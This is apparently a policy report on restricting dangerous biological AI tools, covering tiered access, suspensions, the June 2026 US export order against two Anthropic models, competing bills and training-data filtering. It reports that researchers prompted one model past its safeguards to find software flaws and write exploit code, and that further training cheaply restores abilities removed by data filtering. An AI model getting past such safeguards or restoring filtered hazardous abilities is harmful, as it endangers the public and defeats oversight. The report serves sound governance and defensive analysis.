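Makers of biological design tools have had less guidance. Carter and Butchello wrote a framework for NTI after interviewing developers, funders and biosecurity experts. Under it, users face stricter checks when the tool is more dangerous or when they receive more of it. Users of a hosted tool can't strip out its safeguards, so they face lighter checks at every risk level above the lowest.

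| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may download the full model | Who may use it on the developer's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2: low | Covers proteins or genomes from many kinds of organism, but nobody has tested its designs in a laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3: medium | Designs variants of one virus used in gene therapy | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
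| 4: high | Learned from the genomes of high-risk pathogens and from new laboratory results about them | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

A user can show legitimacy at the basic level with a working email address or phone number and a link to a relevant institution or group. If the developer also requires a reason for using the tool, the user must give stronger proof of identity, for example in a video call, and show some connection to science, such as publications. For a specific project, the developer might read the grant documents or ask a colleague of the applicant to confirm the plans. DNA suppliers often demand more for their riskiest orders, including a signature from the institution's biosafety officer.

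Some companies already work in a similar way, partly for commercial reasons. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3, its protein-structure tool, on its servers, but gives the weights only to users who show an academic or other non-commercial affiliation. EvolutionaryScale hosts its ESM3 protein model and openly releases only a smaller version, for academic research.

The framework's weak point is the choice of level. Developers may choose it themselves, and a developer who wants many users has a reason to pick a low one. Carter and Butchello recommend involving biosecurity experts but accept that many developers have no access to them. The right level can also change. If a laboratory later shows that a level 2 tool's designs work, the developer can tighten the checks on hosted users but can't recall the downloaded copies. Starting with hosted access would be safer for any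 tool whose level is in doubt.

Running the checks costs money. Even a simple registration system may be too much for a university group to maintain when its staff change every few years, and the higher levels require people to make difficult judgements year after year. Carter and Butchello want funders to pay for shared platforms that host many tools and check users once for all of them.

### Release to defenders, removal and suspension

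In a staged release, the developer gives the tool first to people who can prepare defences against its misuse, as Anthropic did in cyber security with its Mythos models. In biology the first users might be DNA suppliers and public-health laboratories. Microsoft and IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation, apply a related idea to a study of weaknesses in synthesis screening, offering its riskier data and tools through tiered access instead of publishing everything.

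A staged release makes everyone outside the chosen organisations wait, including their competitors. The delay achieves little unless defenders can use the time, for example to update their screening. It is also too late to stage the release of a tool that is already on sale.

Removing a function is simpler than restricting who can use it, because nobody has to decide who deserves access. Anthropic came close to doing this for a whole subject when it blocked almost all biology in Fable 5. Some experts would go further and avoid building certain functions at all. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report that some favour task-specific research tools that can't plan and act on their own as AI agents do. Removal deprives trustworthy scientists of the function, and it fails if users can get the same result by combining the remaining functions or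 switching to another tool.

A suspension stops all use of the developer's own service. It is the best choice if the developer can't isolate the dangerous function or doesn't know why its safeguards are failing. But it also interrupts medical research, and some customers may switch permanently to a less careful supplier or an open-weight tool. A developer can suspend a tool voluntarily, or a government can force it to, as with the two Anthropic models in June 2026.

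### Small laboratories and poorer countries

Checks on institutions favour scientists at well-known institutions. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that common measures of legitimacy are often biased against new or poorly funded organisations, particularly in the Global South. A young researcher at a small university in Malawi may have no publications, institutional email address or grant, but may still be studying a local outbreak. Such researchers have good reason to complain about the present schemes. Anthropic and OpenAI started with American organisations, and OpenAI's security and governance requirements are easier for a drug company to meet than for a laboratory with four staff.

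One reply, from Carter and Butchello, is that hosting a tool can bring in more users than releasing it openly, even with some checks. A scientist who downloads a large model needs powerful computers and the skill to run it, whereas someone using a hosted tool may need only a web browser. This argument is persuasive at levels 1 and 2, where hosted users need no checks. At the higher levels, hosting helps only users who pass the checks.

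The checks can also be more flexible. Under NTI's framework, someone who lacks the usual credentials can offer a reasonable explanation instead, and one interviewee wanted people rather than software to make the decisions. But a malicious applicant can invent a good explanation. A trusted third party could reduce that risk by vouching for the applicant. CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccine development, plans tiered managed access to its own platform of data and AI tools for pandemic preparedness. The platform's users will include researchers, health officials and vaccine manufacturers around the world. An organisation like CEPI may know a small laboratory that a software company has never heard of.

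Free or discounted access saves scientists money but doesn't give them models they are barred from using. Anthropic is offering 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists around the world, for which the head of a laboratory at an academic or non-profit institution has to apply. Biologists and chemists who join are still limited to the Opus models, so a biologist in a poor country may save money and still not get the model that a verified American competitor uses.

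The complaint is strong against rules that exclude whole countries or accept only large institutions. Anthropic's own 30-day review found that even research linked to adversarial state institutions is mostly ordinary civilian science. The complaint is much weaker against checks on a few dangerous functions, provided that applicants can offer different kinds of evidence, learn why they were refused and appeal. Some of Carter and Butchello's interviewees warned that foreign scientists might have difficulty using a platform run by the US government, so an international body may be a better host for tools with users in many countries.

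### The measures in Cases A and B

Filters suit the danger in Case A because the chatbot's help matters most to novices, whom filters stop best. The company can block the task the same day and send flagged requests to a weaker model, after checking that it doesn't give the same help. The company should then search its records for people who have already asked. If it keeps data for only 30 days, it may find nothing about a user who got help in the spring.

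Checking every user's identity would be excessive, since most never ask about advanced biology. The company could check only those who want the blocked function for their work, and give priority to laboratories that depend on it. The evaluator should test the new filter before the company relies on it. If the filter fails, the company should remove the function for everyone. It should suspend the whole chatbot only if it can't remove the function alone.

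Case B calls for more emphasis on checking customers than on filtering. The twenty-person firm can't rely on a filter, because nobody can reliably predict which of its tool's designs would be dangerous. But it has only a few hundred customers and probably already invoices most of them. If it has 300 and each check takes an hour, two employees could finish in about four weeks. The firm could restore the suspended function to each laboratory as it passes.

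Once a government laboratory has confirmed the danger, the firm should treat the function as level 4 under the NTI framework. For a hosted tool, that means applicants must provide strong proof of identity, show a link to science and give a reason for using it. The firm could reasonably ask them to describe a specific project as well, because it has no specialist to monitor their use afterwards. It will need outside help with the hardest applications, perhaps from the national coordinator or a research funder that knows the applicant.

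The scientist who reported the danger would pass all these checks, but so would a malicious colleague in the same laboratory. The firm should therefore record the designs that customers produce with the restored function, and agree with the coordinator in advance on what would justify a closer look.

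## Legal powers to force a restriction

A developer may refuse to restrict its tool because it disputes the danger or doesn't want to lose the income. Officials then need a legal power to compel it, and Congress has never written one for AI tools. In June 2026 the Commerce Department instead used export law to force Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order concerned the models' ability to find and exploit software flaws, not biology, but it is the nearest precedent because US officials would probably try the same power if a developer refused in Case A.

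### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 was open to everyone and had filters that blocked most cyber work. Mythos 5 went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

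Accounts differ on what happened next. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company refused, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* cites a source familiar with Anthropic, who said that officials had not mentioned a national security threat before giving the company 90 minutes to comply. Officials and executives had been talking in what Politico described as "a whirlwind series of phone calls", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

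Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It was an is-informed letter, which the Commerce Department uses to notify one company privately that it now needs an export licence for a named item. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before Anthropic could provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The order did not cover US citizens or lawful permanent residents. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, set no end date and did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

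Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it responded to the restriction on foreigners by disabling both models for everyone that evening. Checking people as they logged in would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many people reach a model through another company's software, which passes their requests on automatically. The shutdown also cut off the cyber defenders the models were supposed to help. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restriction, according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

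Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. The new filter also blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5, without a licence, to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and its own foreign staff. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained under the original order.

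Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of the "diversion risks" (the danger that the models would reach the wrong users), according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. DW reports that he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to tell them about serious jailbreaks. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after almost 19 days.

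### Is an answer an export?

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Both grounds cover only exports and similar transfers. The order's legality therefore depends on whether a person receives an export by typing a question into a model on Anthropic's servers and reading the reply.

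Under the deemed-export rule, sharing technology with a foreign person can count as an export even if nothing leaves the country. Rozenshtein, a law professor, considers a model's weights the clearest case, since the weights are the technology itself. A Canadian engineer at Anthropic who worked directly with the weights would probably receive a deemed export, while an ordinary user never sees them.

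Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that an AI tool's answer is probably not an export. The export rules require a "release" of technology, and Commerce explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. Commerce had also told cloud companies in three advisory opinions, the latest in 2014, that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have that power.

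Commerce could reply that access gives the technology away gradually through distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this with sharing the machine-readable version of an ordinary program. A skilled engineer can sometimes recover the source code from that version, yet the rules do not treat giving it to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. Even if distillation did count, it could more easily justify limiting unusually heavy use than banning a single question.

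The government's better argument is that export rules cover the models' answers. The rules define technology broadly, as information needed to develop, produce or use certain items. Rozenshtein suggests that this arguably covers an answer that would help a foreign adversary carry out a cyberattack. However, Lutnick named the models in his letter, not particular answers, and did not say which controlled items the answers would help anyone make. To justify banning every answer, the government would also have to claim that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous ones from the rest.

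Rozenshtein calls the legal framework "facially plausible", while Mayer Brown says using the military-intelligence rule against every foreign person in the world is unprecedented. The case for a narrow order seems reasonable, but the case for the order Lutnick sent is weak.

### What the evidence supported

The government has not published its evidence. According to Sacks, the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, and the order was a last resort against a company that had put a consumer product ahead of safety. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order was based on an evaluation of the risk of the model spreading. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's AI testing centre, according to S&P Global (2026).

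Anthropic disputed the danger from the start, saying in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass and that other public models could find the same flaws. It later tested whether eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the one attack code demonstration in Amazon's report, and all eight could. If that result holds, Fable 5 gave no uplift on that task. Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

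These are mostly the company's claims about its own product, but it named the models it tested, and the government has not published any tests in response. On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better case about this bypass. Still, when officials first learn that someone has bypassed the safeguards on an exceptionally capable model, they can't know how far the failure extends. That uncertainty could justify a pause of several days for testing, but it does not justify an order with no end date.

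Anthropic also objected more broadly that no developer can make a model impossible to jailbreak, so a government that recalled a model over any bypass would stop almost every new release. The company proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many harmful tasks it opens up, how much effort an attack would still take, and how easily others could find the technique. Officials could use a similar scale for biological findings, though they would also need to account for the laboratory work required to turn an answer into a weapon.

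The order also bypassed checks that apply to ordinary export licences. Kessler testified that is-informed letters do not need formal agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans sent Lutnick twelve questions in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, whether unrestricted models had the same capability, and what criteria Commerce would use to lift the order. Without those criteria, a company can't plan how to get a restriction lifted.

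### A lawsuit without a ruling

Anthropic complied with the order and didn't sue, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. Legion is a Californian company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June, asked the judge to set the order aside and described the harm to its business as "existential". Its lawyers argued that Commerce had exceeded the export statute, among other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

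Legion dropped the case once access returned. Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, confirms the dismissal in its notice *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No court has therefore ruled on whether an answer from a hosted model is an export, and Commerce could send the same kind of letter again. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the government has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate voluntarily.

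Even a plaintiff that kept going would find it hard to win. Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 export law from the statute that people normally use to challenge a federal agency. A challenger has to show that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, and can't win just by showing that the department weighed the evidence badly.

Courts sometimes examine national security claims closely. In a separate dispute, a federal judge ruled in August that the Pentagon had unlawfully labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and said that invoking national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). But a divided appeals court in Washington allowed the Pentagon to exclude Claude from its supply chain, and Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ.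 To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Such litigation takes months, so an order that lasts less than three weeks will usually expire before a judge can assess it.

### What would differ for biology

A biological order would have firmer legal support in one respect. Export regulations require a licence for any item within their scope if the exporter knows it will be used to design, make, stockpile or use biological weapons. Commerce can also send an is-informed letter when it sees an unacceptable risk of such use. The rule applies worldwide, so it would fit a global restriction much better than the military-intelligence rule did. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has fairly regularly used its authority to control exports linked to weapons of mass destruction to send such letters to exporters of chips and chip-making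 equipment.

Commerce could still act only if there were an export. The argument that an AI tool's answer can be technology is stronger in biology, because US export controls already cover many dangerous pathogens and toxins, certain genetic material from them, and the technology for developing or producing them. Unpublished instructions for producing a listed pathogen could be controlled technology whether a person or an AI tool wrote them. But a newly designed pathogen might not be on the list, in which case Commerce would have to rely on the weapons rule alone.

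The regulations exempt published technology and software, meaning anything the public can get without restrictions on passing it on, such as the contents of library books and open websites. Much of what a chatbot tells a novice comes from such sources, but the uplift may come from choosing the right pieces and explaining why an experiment failed. It is unclear whether the law would treat that advice as new information or as a summary of published information. The *Harvard Law Review* essay suggests that Anthropic could have used the exemption for the models themselves, since they were widely available. That seems doubtful, because the public could use Fable 5 but couldn't obtain a copy. An open-weight tool fits the exemption far better, so this power has little force in Case C.

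The closest control on biological design tools covers software for DNA synthesisers. Since 2021, exporters have needed a licence to send such software to many destinations if it is designed for certain automated machines that make or assemble DNA and can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequences. A design tool that only produces a sequence is outside this control unless its makers designed it for one of those machines. A firm that connects its tool to a synthesiser might already need an export licence without knowing it.

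Commerce could extend that entry to design tools with a defined dangerous capability. The rule would be public and treat all companies alike, but the synthesiser control took about 11 months from proposal to final rule. Mayer Brown suggests a faster alternative, a temporary category of the control list for items Commerce has not yet permanently classified. Commerce used this category in January 2020 for software that trains neural networks to analyse geospatial images. To use it for biology, Commerce would first need an agreed technical definition of the dangerous capability.

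Export law also restricts people by citizenship and residency, which is the wrong test for biological risk. The June order targeted foreigners because its legal basis was the risk from foreign intelligence services. A pandemic started by an American would be just as deadly, yet an export order leaves every US citizen and permanent resident free to use the tool. Americans lost access in June only because Anthropic couldn't separate them from foreign users. A company with the identity checks described earlier could comply by excluding only foreigners, so a Canadian vaccine researcher in Boston would lose the dangerous function while a malicious American kept it.

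Sanctions law would not solve this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay points out that the president's economic emergency powers cover more kinds of transaction than export law does, and that US sanctions on Russia already reach some cloud services. But those powers also depend on a foreign connection, and Congress has barred the president from using them to restrict "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

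Evidence of a biological danger would also be harder to share. Amazon's report concerned software flaws, so Anthropic could test the claims on its own computers. A biological finding may take weeks to check with harmless substitutes, and officials may hesitate to put the details in a letter or a court file. Officials would then ask companies to act without seeing the evidence more often, and with better reason. A judge could examine the evidence in private, but only if the law gave the court a role while the order was still in force.

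### The rival bills in Congress

Several bills would replace export letters with a power designed for AI. The most developed is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier model after finding in writing that it presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could also issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, provisional orders could lapse after about 45 days, while final ones would generally last up to 90 days and could be renewed. Courts would have to handle legal challenges quickly. Defying an order could bring civil penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day and, if the violation was wilful, up to ten years in prison. The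 bill is still in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

A second House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the Department of Homeland Security a similar emergency power, to be used in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. It would also require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow down or stop them, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026). The developer of a hosted tool already has that ability.

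Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. It would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge before blocking a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and meet thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage that mirror California's. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators who found such a risk would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours. Commerce would need to prove its case separately, and no other federal agency could suspend a model.

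The draft requires more than Anthropic proposed in June. The company's policy framework would have let governments block models posing a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Such a risk need not be imminent. Anthropic published the framework before it experienced a shutdown itself.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the October draft could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. The judge would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a ban would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft doesn't require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.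 That omission may matter less than it seems, since the judge would already be deciding whether the model posed an imminent risk of mass casualties. The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. Anthropic has promised to rewrite its wording on state laws.

There is a fair argument for requiring a judge's approval before a restriction, because an administration could otherwise use a safety power to punish a company it dislikes. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon when the June letter arrived. Days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for giving the government a blocking power with protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". A written finding under the FRONTIER Act offers some protection, but the officials who want the restriction would write it.

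The word "imminent" is a bigger problem for biology than the choice between a judge and an official. A finding shows what a tool can do, but usually not whether anyone is about to use it in an attack. In the worked example for Case B, suspending the function was justified after one positive test, although the assumed chance of a serious attack during those four weeks was 1 in 10,000. Few judges would call that imminent, and on an ordinary reading of the word, the commerce secretary couldn't either under the FRONTIER Act. Unless Congress defines the word broadly, officials with good evidence of a dangerous capability could still have to wait for evidence of a planned attack before restricting the tool.

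A better law would use different tests for short and long orders. The government could restrict the dangerous function for perhaps two weeks if it had credible evidence of substantial uplift. A judge would review that order within days, seeing secret evidence if necessary. To extend it, the government would have to show that the danger was real and that milder measures had failed. Some orders would be mistaken, but those would end quickly. The provisional order comes from the FRONTIER Act, and the independent judge comes from Anthropic's draft.

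All these bills concern the largest developers. Even the June framework from Anthropic (2026) covered only companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and have either $500 million in annual AI revenue or over $1 billion in annual AI research spending. The makers of most biological design tools are far below those thresholds. An is-informed letter has no size threshold, so it is the only one of these powers that could reach a small American design firm, although it has the weakest legal basis.

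Congress may pass none of the bills soon. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, have been negotiating a separate bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited sources who considered that bill the only viable option before 2027. According to Bot Mutiny, Senator Maria Cantwell and some safety groups want the government to have a larger role in reviewing models than the negotiators have offered.

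### The European Union, Britain and China

The European Union has already passed a law granting the power that Congress is debating. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. It can also ask for new safeguards if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation by alerting the AI Office. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026.

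The Act calls such a measure a request, but a provider that ignores it risks a fine. Officials may first hold a structured dialogue with the company, and the Commission can make any promises the company offers there legally binding. The dialogue gives the company a chance to answer the evidence, which Anthropic says it lacked in June, but it also takes time. The Act has no emergency procedure for these models with a deadline in hours or days, and a company willing to pay a fine could leave a dangerous function running while the Commission worked towards imposing one.

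British ministers have no equivalent power over AI models. Like Commerce, they can tell an exporter that it needs a licence because its software or technology may contribute to weapons of mass destruction, but this would not stop a tool's use inside Britain. They could make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, but only if an emergency has happened or is about to happen and existing law is inadequate. The regulations lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case. Ministers didn't use this power even during the Covid-19 pandemic, so they are unlikely to use it in response to an evaluator's report about a chatbot.

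China took a different view of hosted tools from Lutnick's when it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt. The draft would therefore do little to stop foreign users from getting dangerous biological help from a chatbot in Beijing. Inside China, the 2023 rules on generative AI let officials order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious.

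| Power | Speed | Evidence required | Review | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US is-informed letter | Hours | Commerce's own judgement that the risk is unacceptable | Very limited, and probably too late for a short order | When Commerce withdraws it |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Probably days, with a provisional order | Written finding of imminent catastrophic risk; a preliminary determination for a provisional order | Courts must act quickly | About 45 days for a provisional order; up to 90 for a final one, renewable |
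| Anthropic's draft bill | As fast as a court will act | Proof to a judge of a foreseeable and imminent risk of mass harm | A judge decides before any restriction | As the judge orders |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Probably weeks or months | For new safeguards, an evaluation that raises serious and substantiated concern | EU courts can review fines | No fixed end; binding promises can close the case |
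| British emergency regulations | Days | An emergency that has happened or is about to, with no adequate existing law | Parliament within seven days, and the courts | After 30 days at most, unless ministers make new ones |
| China's draft export controls | Slow to list a technology, faster once it is listed | The technology is on the list, whatever an individual tool can do | Officials decide on licences | When officials change the list |

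### Forcing a restriction in Cases A and B

The company in Case A has strong commercial reasons to block the dangerous task before anyone orders it to. If it refuses because it thinks the evaluator is wrong, the US government's fastest option is an is-informed letter on biological weapons grounds, though a court might later find that the letter exceeded the Commerce Department's powers.

Commerce could avoid some of the mistakes it made in June. It could describe the dangerous task in the letter and offer to license the rest of the chatbot immediately if the company blocks that task for everyone. That would keep the chatbot available to millions of harmless users and also block the task for Americans, whom an export order can't reach directly. Commerce should state in the letter what evidence would end the restriction, and the letter should expire after a few weeks unless Commerce renews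 it. Officials could show the evaluator's results to a few of the company's staff in person. Export law doesn't require any of these steps.

If Anthropic's draft were law, the Commerce Department would have to go to court with an evaluator's report but no known attacker. The company could point to the millions of people using its chatbot for other things, and the judge would probably ask why the risk was imminent. The government would have a better chance under the FRONTIER Act, because it could act first on a preliminary determination. The European Commission might already know of the finding from the company's updated risk report. It could then negotiate a binding promise to filter the task, but the promise would cover only users in the European Union and might not take effect for months.

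Case B is legally harder, even though the firm is small. Its tool isn't a general-purpose model, so the Commission can't use Article 93. National authorities can order the withdrawal of other AI systems that break the AI Act, but the Act may not cover a tool built and sold solely for scientific research. A US export letter would not normally apply to a European firm's own technology.

The firm's government has a European version of the is-informed letter. Under the EU's dual-use export regulation, a national authority can tell an exporter that it needs permission to send unlisted software or technology outside the EU if it may contribute to biological weapons. The regulation counts making software or technology available electronically as an export, though it is still uncertain whether that includes a hosted tool's answers. The letter could restrict access for customers in Brazil or Japan,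 but not for customers inside the EU.

To restrict access for customers inside the EU, the government would have to rely on its own police or emergency law, which differs from country to country. Persuading the firm would probably work better, because the firm has no specialist to tell it that the scientist is wrong and would not want to be the source of an attack. Money may be the main obstacle, but the firm would bear only part of the €1 million that a four-week suspension cost in the worked example. The government could offer to cover the firm's losses in exchange for an immediate suspension, and could have an agreement the same afternoon.

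## What can be done once a tool is freely downloadable

Officials could not strike a deal like that in Case C, because the university no longer controls its tool. People on several continents already have copies that they can run privately and alter. The government that first hears of the danger may also have no authority over the university, since the researcher who discovered the danger works in another country.

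A government can still make it somewhat harder to get the tool, or a more dangerous version of it. It can also strengthen defences, such as DNA screening and vaccines, that work whichever tool an attacker has used.

### How common open release is

The Global Risk Index, published in 2025 by RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, rated 13 of 57 leading biological tools as high concern, and eight of those 13 were fully open. Officials could examine those eight one by one, but the list would soon be out of date. Most of the 57 had appeared in the 18 months before the research, and they came from 24 countries, according to Zakaria's *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (2026). Chan and colleagues report that developers released almost as many biological tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined.

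A separate survey of 375 biological AI tools found safeguards against misuse in only 3% of them. One reason is that companies developed refusals and content filters for chatbots, and these work poorly on design tools.

Open-weight chatbots are a problem too. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* finds the strongest protections in a handful of capable closed models, but warns that these protections give little practical security if people can use a capable open-weight model that answers the same questions.

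### Taking the tool down

The university in Case C could remove the weights from its own page and ask hosting sites to delete their copies. Newcomers would then have to find a copy on another site or get one from a colleague, which might deter casual users but probably not determined ones.

Delisting also makes it harder for other scientists to check results that depend on the tool, and a sudden removal may lead people to suspect that there is something worth finding. The university could instead leave the page up and require new users to apply for the weights, which some hosting sites allow. This would probably attract less attention than removing the page.

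Officials would mostly have to rely on persuasion, because US export controls exempt published software and the hosting site may be in a third country. They can reasonably ask for a takedown, but a takedown prevents so little harm that they shouldn't spend days negotiating one before warning DNA suppliers and health agencies.

### Leaving dangerous data out of training

A developer can try to remove the danger before release by leaving hazardous material out of the training data. Developers did this with certain viruses for the genome model Evo 2, and with viral proteins for the open version of the protein model ESM3.

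Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found that filtering training data was selective but not durable in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, an October study partly from Britain's AI Security Institute. They trained protein models of five sizes, some on a full set of data and others without viral proteins. The filtered models predicted sequences and the effects of mutations about as well as the unfiltered ones on non-viral proteins, but they did worse on viral proteins, and the gap grew with model size. Larger models are generally better at predicting what a mutation will do, but the filtered models got only about 36% of that improvement for viral proteins, compared with 99% for other proteins.

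When the researchers trained the filtered models further on the missing data, the models regained almost all the lost performance. For the largest model, this took less than $80 of computing time. The cost rose with model size, so filtering might protect a much larger model better. The study covers only one family of models, and it measures how well they predict viral proteins, not whether they could help anyone cause harm.

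Further training improved the performance of Evo 2, a genome model, on viruses, but Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how well it would have done if its developers had left nothing out of its training data. It is therefore unclear how much of the missing ability the further training restored. For chatbots, undoing data filtering takes far more computing than undoing the training that teaches a finished model to refuse dangerous requests. Even so, Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filtering in one published experiment would cost less than $100.

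Some people who could afford this lack the skill to do it, but skill may become less of a barrier. The Frontier Model Forum warns that AI agents may help users restore abilities that developers filtered out, or imitate a restricted tool using published papers and open software.

Filtering is still worth doing when the tool's users don't need the ability it removes, because it only slightly reduces performance on other tasks and gives unskilled users a weaker tool. But it is a poor reason for a developer to publish weights it would otherwise have kept on its own servers.

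### Controlling new data

Maiwald and colleagues found that their models needed data about a family of viruses to predict its proteins well, and did not readily generalize from other families. This is encouraging because people who can't get the missing data should find it much harder to restore a model's missing ability.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes restricting biological data according to how much it is likely to add to an AI model's dangerous capabilities. The proposal has five Biosecurity Data Levels, and the vast majority of biological data would stay at level 0.

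| Level | Kind of data, in general terms | Main control on access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below | None required |
| 1 | General data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with records of use |
| 2 | Data on traits such as which species a virus can infect, for families that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited identity |
| 3 | Data on traits such as how easily a virus spreads, for families likely to infect people | Approval of each use |
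| 4 | Data on virus variants more dangerous than the natural forms, for families that could cause human pandemics | Screening before access, with the closest monitoring |

At levels 3 and 4, scientists would work in a "trusted research environment", a secure computer system where they run their own code on the data without downloading it. They could take out only results that had been checked. If a scientist trained a model there on highly hazardous data, the model's weights would have to stay inside, so nobody could release it as an open-weight tool.

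The rules would apply only to newly created data, because governments can't recall what is already public. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write them. Bloomfield and colleagues would prefer not to give this job to the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, because a funder may not be objective about the risks of work it pays for. The rules would also bind privately funded scientists. Applicants would get a decision by a fixed deadline and could appeal, and officials would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a serious outbreak.

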